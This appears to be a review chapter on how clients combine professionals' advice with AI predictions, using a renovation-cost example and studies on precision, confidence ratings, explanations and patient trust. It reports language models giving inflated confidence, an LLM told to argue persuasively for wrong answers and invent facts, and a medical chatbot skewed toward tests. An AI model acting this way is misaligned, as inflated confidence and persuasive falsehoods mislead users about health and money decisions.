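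The researchers' results fit the explanation that people take the digits in a precise price as a sign that the seller has researched the house's value. Participants' ratings of the seller's competence accounted for the pattern among both agents and amateurs. The researchers also tested whether a precise price might make people think in smaller steps, so that they move less far away from it. That should affect agents and amateurs alike, and the precision of participants' own counteroffers did not account for the pattern. The agents knew that sellers don't normally price houses to the cent, so they took €978,781.63 as a sign of incompetence. If the seller gave a good reason for the exact figure, the penalty disappeared.

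An asking price is only a rough analogy for a model's forecast because sellers want a high price, but the experiment suggests how the couple and their architect could draw different conclusions from the same output. The estimate of $412,300 has four significant digits, a level of precision that impressed both amateurs and agents. If the program printed $412,318.46, the couple would probably trust it more and the architect less. A note that the estimate came from 8,000 comparable projects might persuade her too, even if few of those projects involved old brick houses.

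Precise wording has a weaker effect than precise numbers. For a 2026 University of Washington thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su showed 227 people a conversation in which a woman asks a chatbot about a security alert or about wearing a mask. In one version, the chatbot replied with a short numbered list of instructions, and in the other it gave much the same steps along with sympathy and questions about her worries. The numbered list raised trust in the chatbot's competence by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and the difference could be due to chance (p = .079).

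Su also found that participants who thought the chatbot competent were much more likely to say they would follow its advice. Feeling emotionally supported made no clear difference overall once Su accounted for competence, though it did matter in the low-risk scenarios. The chatbot's replies contained almost no figures, so the thesis doesn't contradict the experiments on numbers. People may take numbers as a stronger sign of competence than tidy sentences.

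### A language model's stated confidence

A language model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "85% confident," which looks like the calibrated probability that a client needs. In a Google DeepMind study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence in the answer. Later, they saw the answer again and had to either commit to it as their reply to a user or say "I don't know." If stated confidence estimates the chance of being right, it should predict the model's choice only to the extent that it predicts correctness.

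Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness. In four models that answered without writing out their reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It predicted the later choice better, with an AUROC up to 0.26 higher. The probabilities that the models computed while choosing an answer were a better guide to correctness, at 0.62 to 0.80, but users can't see them in many widely used models.

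The worst case was Gemma 4, which rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on a difficult multiple-choice test. None of the four models answered even half of that test correctly. Kumaran found the same gap between confidence and correctness in four reasoning models, which do write out intermediate steps, on four tests of varying difficulty. A high rating therefore mainly indicates that the model will commit to its answer.

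Users disagree about what a confidence percentage means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users in the United States. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during their interview. One participant assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

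Eight interviews can't show how common each interpretation is, but a user's interpretation affects what they do next. A user who thinks 85% means "already checked" has no reason to check again, while one who takes it as a probability should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, and looking it up online was the most common.

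### Explanations that persuade

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, and a client who lacks the professional's knowledge may not notice the flaw in a wrong one. Explanations should therefore be less help in catching errors than they would be if wrong answers were hard to argue for. The largest recent experiment on this concerns skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared members of the public with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

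In the first part, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph both with and without an AI prediction. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly ten. Some participants saw only the prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

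Participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how the change depended on whether the AI was right.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

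The written explanation made people follow the AI more often, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs, people with the written explanation still gained the most overall, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a worse model, the written explanation would be worse than the prediction alone once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%, and readers usually don't know whether their model is above that threshold.

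The wrong explanations were hard to spot because they rarely invented anything. In one case, the AI labeled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, with the explanation "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Doctors do look for asymmetry, but the explanations often cited signs like this when they were only partly present or hard to see. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay participants found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues suggest that viewers have to interpret a heat map themselves, while a paragraph gives them a complete story that feels like understanding.

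The 153 physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. With the AI, this rose by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall" against the AI's errors, but the figures exaggerate the protection, because someone who is right about one time in nine has little accuracy to lose. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task, and they did defer to the AI more.

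Physicians also gained less from the written explanation than from the prediction alone (17.7 points against 25.8), although this difference could be due to chance. The explanation did help them judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with the written explanation. Lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when they read an explanation for a wrong prediction. The couple are lay people too, so a paragraph attributing the $412,300 to the age of the house and the price of labor would sound sensible to them even if the model had used the wrong floor area.

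Showing people arguments against an AI's answer as well as for it may reduce misplaced trust. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging correctly. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also saw an explanation arguing for it, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it.

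The evidence that one-sided explanations did harm here is weak. Each group of 25 people made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 58.0% is about four judgments. The one-sided explanation had a larger effect on right answers, raising acceptance from 60.4% to 74.0%, and people who read it judged slightly more answers correctly overall than those who saw no explanation. The evidence for two-sided explanations is a little stronger, since people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But people shown the full text of the model's reasoning had the same overall accuracy as those shown two-sided explanations, 60.4%, and a study this small can't show which is better.

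### Showing the uncertainty

Developers could also show clients how far off a prediction may be. If the developers of the couple's cost model report an average error of 15%, the $412,300 estimate justifies only "roughly $350,000 to $474,000." Many renovations will miss by more than the average, so this range is too narrow to be a 90% prediction interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, fewer than six in ten final bills will fall inside it, and a 90% interval will run from about $285,000 to $540,000. The earlier example interval of $370,000 to $470,000 would require an average error of about 6%.

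If precise numbers raise trust, a range should lower it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Some screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, using a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the text.

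On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The marks shifted opinion only slightly, and about equally for right and wrong answers. People initially trusted percentages less than simple labels, although interviewees had called percentages exact. This suggests that a confidence percentage can remind people that the answer might be wrong. It doesn't refute the precision effect, because "85%" describes how reliable an answer is, while a figure like $412,300 is the answer itself.

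After the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct, the type of mark no longer affected trust. On a five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones, with a larger average drop among people who had seen a high-confidence mark. In InvestmentNews, Oppenheimer cites legal research suggesting that people become more skeptical of someone who is confident and then wrong. Developers who show uncertainty may therefore lose a little trust at first but keep more of it after an error. However, participants in this experiment didn't have to act on the answers, and none of them saw a range around a quantity such as a cost.

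There is less evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show which of the answers marked 85% are wrong. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an output reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

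These experiments asked people to accept or reject an answer. The couple instead have to decide how much money to have available, so a range is more useful to them. From the figure of $412,300 alone, they might conclude that they need another $12,300. But if the typical error is 15%, with no bias in either direction, the chance of going over their $400,000 budget is about 56%. If the model had predicted $387,700, which is $12,300 under budget, the chance would still be about 43%.

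If the couple find another $12,300, they will still have about a 50% chance of running out of money. To have an 80% chance of covering the bill, they need access to about $478,000. If they can't borrow that much, they could agree with the architect before work starts on what to leave out if costs rise.

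## How clients combine a professional's advice with a model's prediction

The architect has told the couple planning the renovation that the work will stay within budget, and a model estimates that it will cost $412,300. The couple also have their own figure in mind, as most people do before they ask for advice. Researchers study how far a source of advice moves people from that first guess.

### From a first guess to a final estimate

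If researchers know the weight a person gives to advice, (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate), they can work out the person's final estimate. Suppose a client guesses that a renovation will cost $380,000 and then hears an estimate of $450,000, which is $70,000 higher. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.55, she raises her estimate by 0.55 × $70,000 = $38,500, to $418,500.

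The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess. If the estimate had been $382,000 and the client had settled on $390,000 because she remembered the kitchen, her weight would be 5, although the advice had little to do with the change. Researchers therefore often drop such cases or cap the weight at one. The formula also needs a number from the adviser, so it wouldn't work for the architect's "within budget," even if a researcher asked the couple for an estimate before and after hearing it.

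The best weight depends on how accurate the client and the adviser are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is:

best weight = (client's typical error)² / [(client's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

A client whose own estimates are typically off by $55,000 should give a weight of about 0.55 to a surveyor whose estimates are typically off by $50,000, and about 0.83 to one whose estimates are off by $25,000. If she gives the more accurate surveyor only 0.55, she is treating him as barely better than herself. People often give good advice too little weight in this way, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

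### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper reporting five experiments. Participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's later forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

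Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and forecast how popular songs would be and whether people would find each other attractive. They all received the same advice, but they moved further toward it when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

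The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while aversion was strongest among people who had. The experiments also involved different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster, whereas someone who gives advice a weight of 0.5 averages it equally with her own estimate. In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly.

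People are also more reluctant to use algorithms when the outcome is hard to predict, which Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) attribute to how people feel about errors of different sizes. Suppose a cost model misses by $30,000 on every job, while a builder is exactly right on half of his jobs and misses by $80,000 on the rest. The builder's average error is $40,000, so the model is more accurate on average. But a client who considers an $80,000 miss less than twice as bad as a $30,000 miss will prefer the builder, because he offers a chance of being exactly right. If costs were easy to predict, the model would be nearly right every time, and the builder would lose this advantage.

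Clients with expertise of their own also give an algorithm's advice less weight. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A client who has renovated three houses may likewise give the $412,300 figure less weight than a first-time owner would. Whether that is a mistake depends on how accurate her own guesses are.

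### Weights for software and a human expert

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a forecasting game that compared advice from software with advice from a human expert. The 69 participants played city managers as a university course assignment. In one task, they forecast how many applications a grant program would receive. They made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then forecast again. The recommendation supposedly came from the city's own system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, but the researchers had written every recommendation in advance.

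| Source of the advice | Weight, all rounds pooled | 95% confidence interval | Weight, averaged per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI has the highest weight in the pooled column, while the human expert has the highest in the column of per-person averages. The rankings differ because the pooled method counts a round more heavily when the advice is far from the first forecast. For example, if someone gives a weight of 0.2 to advice that is 10 units away and 0.6 to advice that is 100 units away, the plain average is 0.4, but the pooled weight is about 0.6.

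The experiment gives no good reason to think that people preferred either the software or the expert. The pooled intervals overlap heavily, and none of the differences between the per-person averages is statistically significant. Each source also came with its own tasks, in the same order for everyone, so the tasks could have caused even a clear difference. Participants did use advice from all three sources without giving up their own forecasts.

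In other rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AI sources. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.28 to personal AI. With these weights, a client who first guessed $380,000, then saw estimates of $450,000 from enterprise AI and $412,300 from personal AI, would end at about $415,000. No round paired the human expert with an AI, so the weights don't show how clients would combine an architect's estimate with a model's. The paper's main contribution is a theory of how advisers should adjust their recommendations when clients may also consult an AI.

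### Errors that nobody reveals

If people turn against algorithms after seeing them fail, it matters whether they can see the failures. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they can in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In most conversations, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

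The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, is the most useful because the researchers randomly decided who learned the correct answers. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right. Participants' confidence in these answers averaged 95%.

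Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to an assistant that had been right four times, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Among those who never learned the answers, 38% gave in to the assistant with the good record and 48% to the one with the bad record. This difference could be due to chance, but participants showed no sign of having noticed the bad record. In an earlier experiment without feedback, where participants were unsure about the fifth question, about 90% gave in regardless of the assistant's record.

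The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so an assistant that made honest mistakes might persuade fewer people. Participants also gave in to the model more often after a conversation (42% of the time) than after a one-line message naming the answer (17%).

The couple are more like the participants who got no feedback, because they will see only one final bill, after they have spent the money. A bank that sees thousands of final bills can much more easily learn whether the model is any good.

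Confidence in a correct answer gave people some protection against a language model's wrong advice. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a language model would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Confidence had a much smaller effect when people started with a wrong answer, so it did less to stop the assistant from correcting them.

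The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, and participants learned the correct answer after each question. The model persuaded participants in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and in about half of their conversations they had to argue against their own answer, so the result is weak evidence about architects or doctors. A good record clearly helped only the model. Participants accepted its final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half of the time. For the human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may expect a machine to keep performing as it has, or the human advisers may have explained even the right answers badly.

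### Comparing expert advice with AI advice

Expert advice and AI advice usually differ in wording as well as source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) separated wording from source in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote advice on eight personal finance problems in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations the same. Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice on ten scales. Some saw who had supposedly written the advice, some saw no source, and some saw a false one.

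Participants rated the planner-style advice above the AI-style advice on nine of the ten scales, including trust and willingness to rely on it, but not on how well it acknowledged risks. The differences were modest, from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. For willingness to rely, the difference was 0.23, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, the average planner-style rating was higher than about 59% of the AI-style ratings.

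Most of this preference came from the writing. Participants still rated the planner style higher on eight scales when they saw no source, and correct labels added little. False labels had some effect, and AI-style advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on overall quality when labeled as a planner's than when unlabeled. Since no planner gave any of the advice, the study doesn't show that people recognize an expert's better judgment. Participants liked advice that sounded like an expert's, which a language model can write on request.

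Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found a preference for AI in a medical study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They collected 150 patient questions and doctors' answers from the website HealthTap, then had GPT-3, an old language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. Lay participants then rated a mix of answers without knowing who had written them.

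Participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. Their trust in the three groups of answers averaged 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 on a five-point scale. The gap between the inaccurate AI answers and the doctors' could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that participants couldn't tell bad AI advice from a doctor's advice. They were also about as willing to follow the bad AI advice as the doctors'. In a separate test, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

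The doctors in this study typed short replies to strangers. Some of the replies were garbled, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. The expert advice in Kapadia and colleagues' study was carefully written, and it did better than the AI's. People in both studies may have been rewarding clear writing.

People still prefer advice that carries a professional's name. Shekar and colleagues told another group of participants who had supposedly written the answers, and participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) describes a survey by Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University in which adults slightly preferred AI-written messages to those written by people, but were more satisfied when the sender said a person had written the message.

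### What patients choose when an AI is part of the visit

In medicine, the choice is increasingly between different ways of combining a clinician with an AI. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs. The researchers varied the features of the visits at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

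| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | +32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | +24.8 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| A clinician is present | +18.4 |
| Developers trained the AI on representative US data | +11.9 |
| The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the AI | +11.1 |
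| The Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital, has certified the AI | +11.1 |
| The local hospital has certified the AI | +7.8 |

The baseline for the three performance figures is an AI that does worse than a general practitioner. For the training data figure, it is a visit that offers no information about the data, and for the other figures, it is a visit that lacks the feature.

Having a clinician present increased respondents' preference for a visit about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equal to one. If these effects add up, respondents would slightly prefer a clinician working with an AI as good as a general practitioner (18.4 + 19.1 = 37.5 points) to an AI that outperforms specialists but works without a clinician (32.5 points). This sum is only a rough guide because the researchers did not estimate the effects of combinations. Every visit in the study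 used AI, so the results also don't show how many people would have preferred a doctor who didn't use it.

Respondents cared most about accuracy, but Bracic and colleagues note that clinics seldom tell patients how well an AI performs or who has checked it. Patients may therefore have to rely on the professional to vouch for it, and this seems to persuade them. Bracic and colleagues report that *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) found that people were much more likely to choose an AI diagnosis if they had evidence of its accuracy or if their primary care clinician encouraged them to use it. When a professional vouches for a model, its prediction and the professional's advice are no longer independent sources for the client. If the architect recommends a cost model, the couple will probably give its figure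 more weight.

### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, most Americans want a professional to stay in charge. In a November Gallup poll, more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI tools making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll of more than 3,400 adults, more than half were open to AI analyzing scans and lab tests under a professional's supervision, but people were wary of AI driving diagnoses (CBS News, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*). Gallup's respondents may have expressed more comfort with AI diagnosis because the question included an override. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that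 a majority of Americans also want more say over whether AI is used in their care.

People also say they doubt AI's accuracy, yet many use it. West Health (2026), a health policy organization that works with Gallup, reports that one in four US adults has used AI for health information or advice, based on a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults. More than half of recent users consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, to supplement their care. Gallup found that only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI-generated health information, though many of the others presumably trust it somewhat. Among recent users, 11% said an AI had given them information or advice they believed was unsafe.

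In a poll of 1,007 adults by the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), only 42% were open to AI being part of their care, a smaller share than in 2024, but 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. West Health, however, found that only a quarter of adults had used AI for health information at all. The polls were only months apart, so the difference probably comes from the questions or the samples, and the true share who relied on AI this way could be much lower than half. Still, both polls suggest that many people act on AI advice they do not fully trust.

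### Why stated trust and measured reliance differ

Survey questions are about AI in general, while people in experiments and at home respond to a particular answer. Someone who distrusts AI may still find a clear paragraph about her own symptoms convincing. In Shekar and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated the answers without knowing their source could not apply a general distrust of AI.

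Survey questions about who should decide also tend to assume that a doctor is available. The alternative to an AI's answer may be a two-week wait for an appointment or no answer at all, and even a little extra effort changes what people use. In part of their game, Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. Participants obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 30% when it had ten. Some of the drop came from people who tried but ran out of time, and the tasks changed along with the codes. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in the ten rounds that required a code, while three obtained it every time. Weight of advice is measured only for people who have seen the advice, so it leaves out those who never look.

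A client can also reasonably give a large weight to a source she considers inaccurate. If she thinks a model typically misses by $90,000 and her own guesses typically miss by $100,000, the formula for the best weight gives the model about 0.55. She could truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't trust the model and still move her estimate more than halfway toward its figure.

People don't always act on their doubts about an assistant. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave an average of 4.0 to the assistant that had been wrong in all of the first four conversations and 3.0 to the one that had been right. Yet they accepted the final answer about as often from the assistant that had been wrong (89% of the time) as from the one that had been right (90%).

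Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, similarly found that people's attitudes toward AI had no association with their choices. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. In a separate set of imagined situations, such as a job interview, people made the choice equivalent to taking only the second box 36.6% of the time when a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7% when an AI had and 10.6% when nobody had.

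Polls and experiments may also err in opposite directions, because people risk nothing by telling a pollster that a doctor should always decide, and almost nothing by accepting a wrong answer about physics in an experiment. Clients with $400,000 at stake would probably check more carefully than the participants did, though most would find it hard to check a cost estimate.

An assurance has another disadvantage compared with a prediction, which none of these studies measured. The couple could sincerely tell a pollster that they trust their architect more than any software and still ask the bank that evening for another $12,300, because only the model gave them a figure to take there.

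## What a visible disagreement does to trust in the professional

The couple's architect will probably hear about the $412,300 prediction, which barely conflicts with her assurance once the model's likely error is considered. But clients now sometimes see a professional and a model disagree outright about the same case, and this can change their opinion of the professional as well as their decision. Most experiments on this are in medicine, where an AI may read the same scan as the doctor.

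### When the AI is more worried than the radiologist

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had found a small nodule. A 7-millimeter nodule carried a 1–2% risk of cancer, and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. A 9-millimeter nodule carried a 5–15% risk, and the advice was to have a PET-CT, a further imaging test, immediately. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four sets of results. Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist's advice from 1 to 6 and chose between waiting and having the PET-CT.

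| Result that participants saw | Agreement with the radiologist | Followed the radiologist's advice | Chose the immediate PET-CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: low risk | 4.55 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Radiologist: low risk; AI: medium risk | 4.01 | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Radiologist: medium risk; AI: low risk | 4.63 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Agreement fell only when the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, even though their measurements differed by only 2 millimeters. In the first three rows, the radiologist reported the same nodule and gave the same advice, so the AI's disagreement alone caused the drop. When the AI advised more testing, participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider (6.82 out of 10, against 7.45 to 7.58 in the other cases) and were less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. An AI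 that agreed with the radiologist didn't improve participants' opinion.

According to the last column, which follows from the other figures because participants had only two options, the AI's warning raised the share choosing the PET-CT by about 15 percentage points, and the radiologist's warning raised it by about 27. Participants gave the radiologist's warning more weight, but a warning from either source influenced their choices. This seems at odds with Madanay and her coauthors' suggestion that patients may trust an AI over a clinician when the AI finds something more.

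The participants' choice of test was reasonable. Whichever source gave the higher number, averaging risks of 1.5% and 10% gives about 6%, which is four times the lower estimate. The extra scan was also hypothetical, so choosing it had no downside for them. Their lower opinion of the radiologist is harder to justify, since they had no information about whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

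Participants' agreement with the radiologist also varied with their general attitudes toward medical care. About 40% were "maximizers," who lean toward taking action, and 19% were "minimizers," who prefer to do only what is necessary. Compared with people in between, maximizers agreed more with the radiologist who found more than the AI (by 0.82 points) and less with the one who found less (by 0.47). Minimizers agreed less with the radiologist who found more (by 0.43 points) but did not clearly agree more with the one who found less. The score of 4.63 in the table therefore averages two opposite reactions. Minimizers may have deferred to the AI both times, or the mention of cancer may have frightened them out of their usual preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

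The researchers assigned the results at random, so the experiment is good evidence that a more worrying AI report lowers agreement with a radiologist, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Most participants were not among the smokers and other high-risk patients who have these scans, and none of them had to pay for a PET-CT or lose a day's work. They also had no information about how often the AI or the radiologist was right.

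An architect who says a project is within budget when a model predicts a large overrun is in much the same position as the radiologist who found less. A surveyor who recommends a new roof when a model rates the old one as sound resembles the radiologist who found more, but clients may react differently to him if his firm also replaces roofs. The radiologist had nothing to sell, while the surveyor may seem to be recommending unnecessary work.

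### Clients who arrive with an AI's answer

In that experiment, the hospital supplied the AI's reading, but many patients now bring their own. 经济观察报's *先问AI再看医生* ("Ask AI first, then see the doctor," 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports a survey of 1,333 people. The China Youth Daily's survey center published it with an online polling company in August 2026. Of those surveyed, 92.0% had used AI to look up a condition or get advice about care, and 69.7% said they take the AI's advice to their doctor. A team at Fudan University separately surveyed 75 doctors, and about 70% had seen patients who had looked up health information with AI.

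The newspaper concludes that nearly seven in ten patients arrive at appointments with an AI's answer. That figure is probably too high, because people who answer online surveys are likely to use AI more than other patients. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured use directly at a public hospital in Sichuan, where 44% of the patients were farmers. When the hospital sent patients a free link to a medical chatbot about a day before their appointment, they used it before only 17% of visits.

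The study was a randomized experiment in June and July 2025, covering 11,666 completed visits to doctors who saw patients both with and without the link. The chatbot's advice favored tests over medicines. It recommended tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that discussed them, but attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It also usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, and the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies. When the researchers gave the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, those models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions.

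The researchers attribute this pattern to liability. A developer risks a lawsuit if a recommended drug harms someone, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The six models' shared lean toward testing could also reflect ordinary medical caution, but the models differed much more on medicines, recommending them without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions. That range suggests that developers' choices matter.

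Patients' access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the whole effect came from patients who used the chatbot, using it cut the chance of a prescription by 27 points and raised the chance of a test by 16. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed medical knowledge that patients had found elsewhere.

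A doctor whose patient has consulted a chatbot is therefore likely to face an AI that recommends more testing, the kind of disagreement that hurt the radiologist. In the hospital's survey, patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit, found communication less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. But several of these estimates were imprecise, only 13% of patients responded, and those with access responded less often. Patients with access were about as likely as the rest to buy their medicines and complete their tests, so any loss of trust had little visible effect on what they did after the visit. Doctors found patients with access less compliant but easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms.

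Sometimes the AI is more reassuring than the professional. The Chinese newspaper describes a mother who typed her three-year-old's asthma symptoms into an AI, which diagnosed an asthma attack and advised inhaled medicine and observation. The pediatrician heard signs of pneumonia and recommended a chest X-ray, but the mother refused because the AI's answer had been clear. Two days later, the child had a high fever and a scan showed extensive pneumonia in both lungs. One newspaper case can't show how common this is, but the mother rejected advice to test more, whereas participants in the lung experiment on average did not hold such advice against the radiologist. She had also asked the AI first, so the doctor had to change an opinion she had already formed.

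### When the AI supports the doctor

Patients may come to trust their doctor more when an AI gives the same answer. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Most said it had strengthened their trust in physicians or left it unchanged. One patient with stomach pain had suspected a virus that was in the news, but the AI and the doctor both blamed recent meals, and the patient became more willing to believe the doctor. Others used AI after a short appointment to work out why the doctor had chosen a drug or a test, which made some of them less suspicious of overprescribing. An AI can thus explain part of the expertise that clients of credence goods usually can't see.

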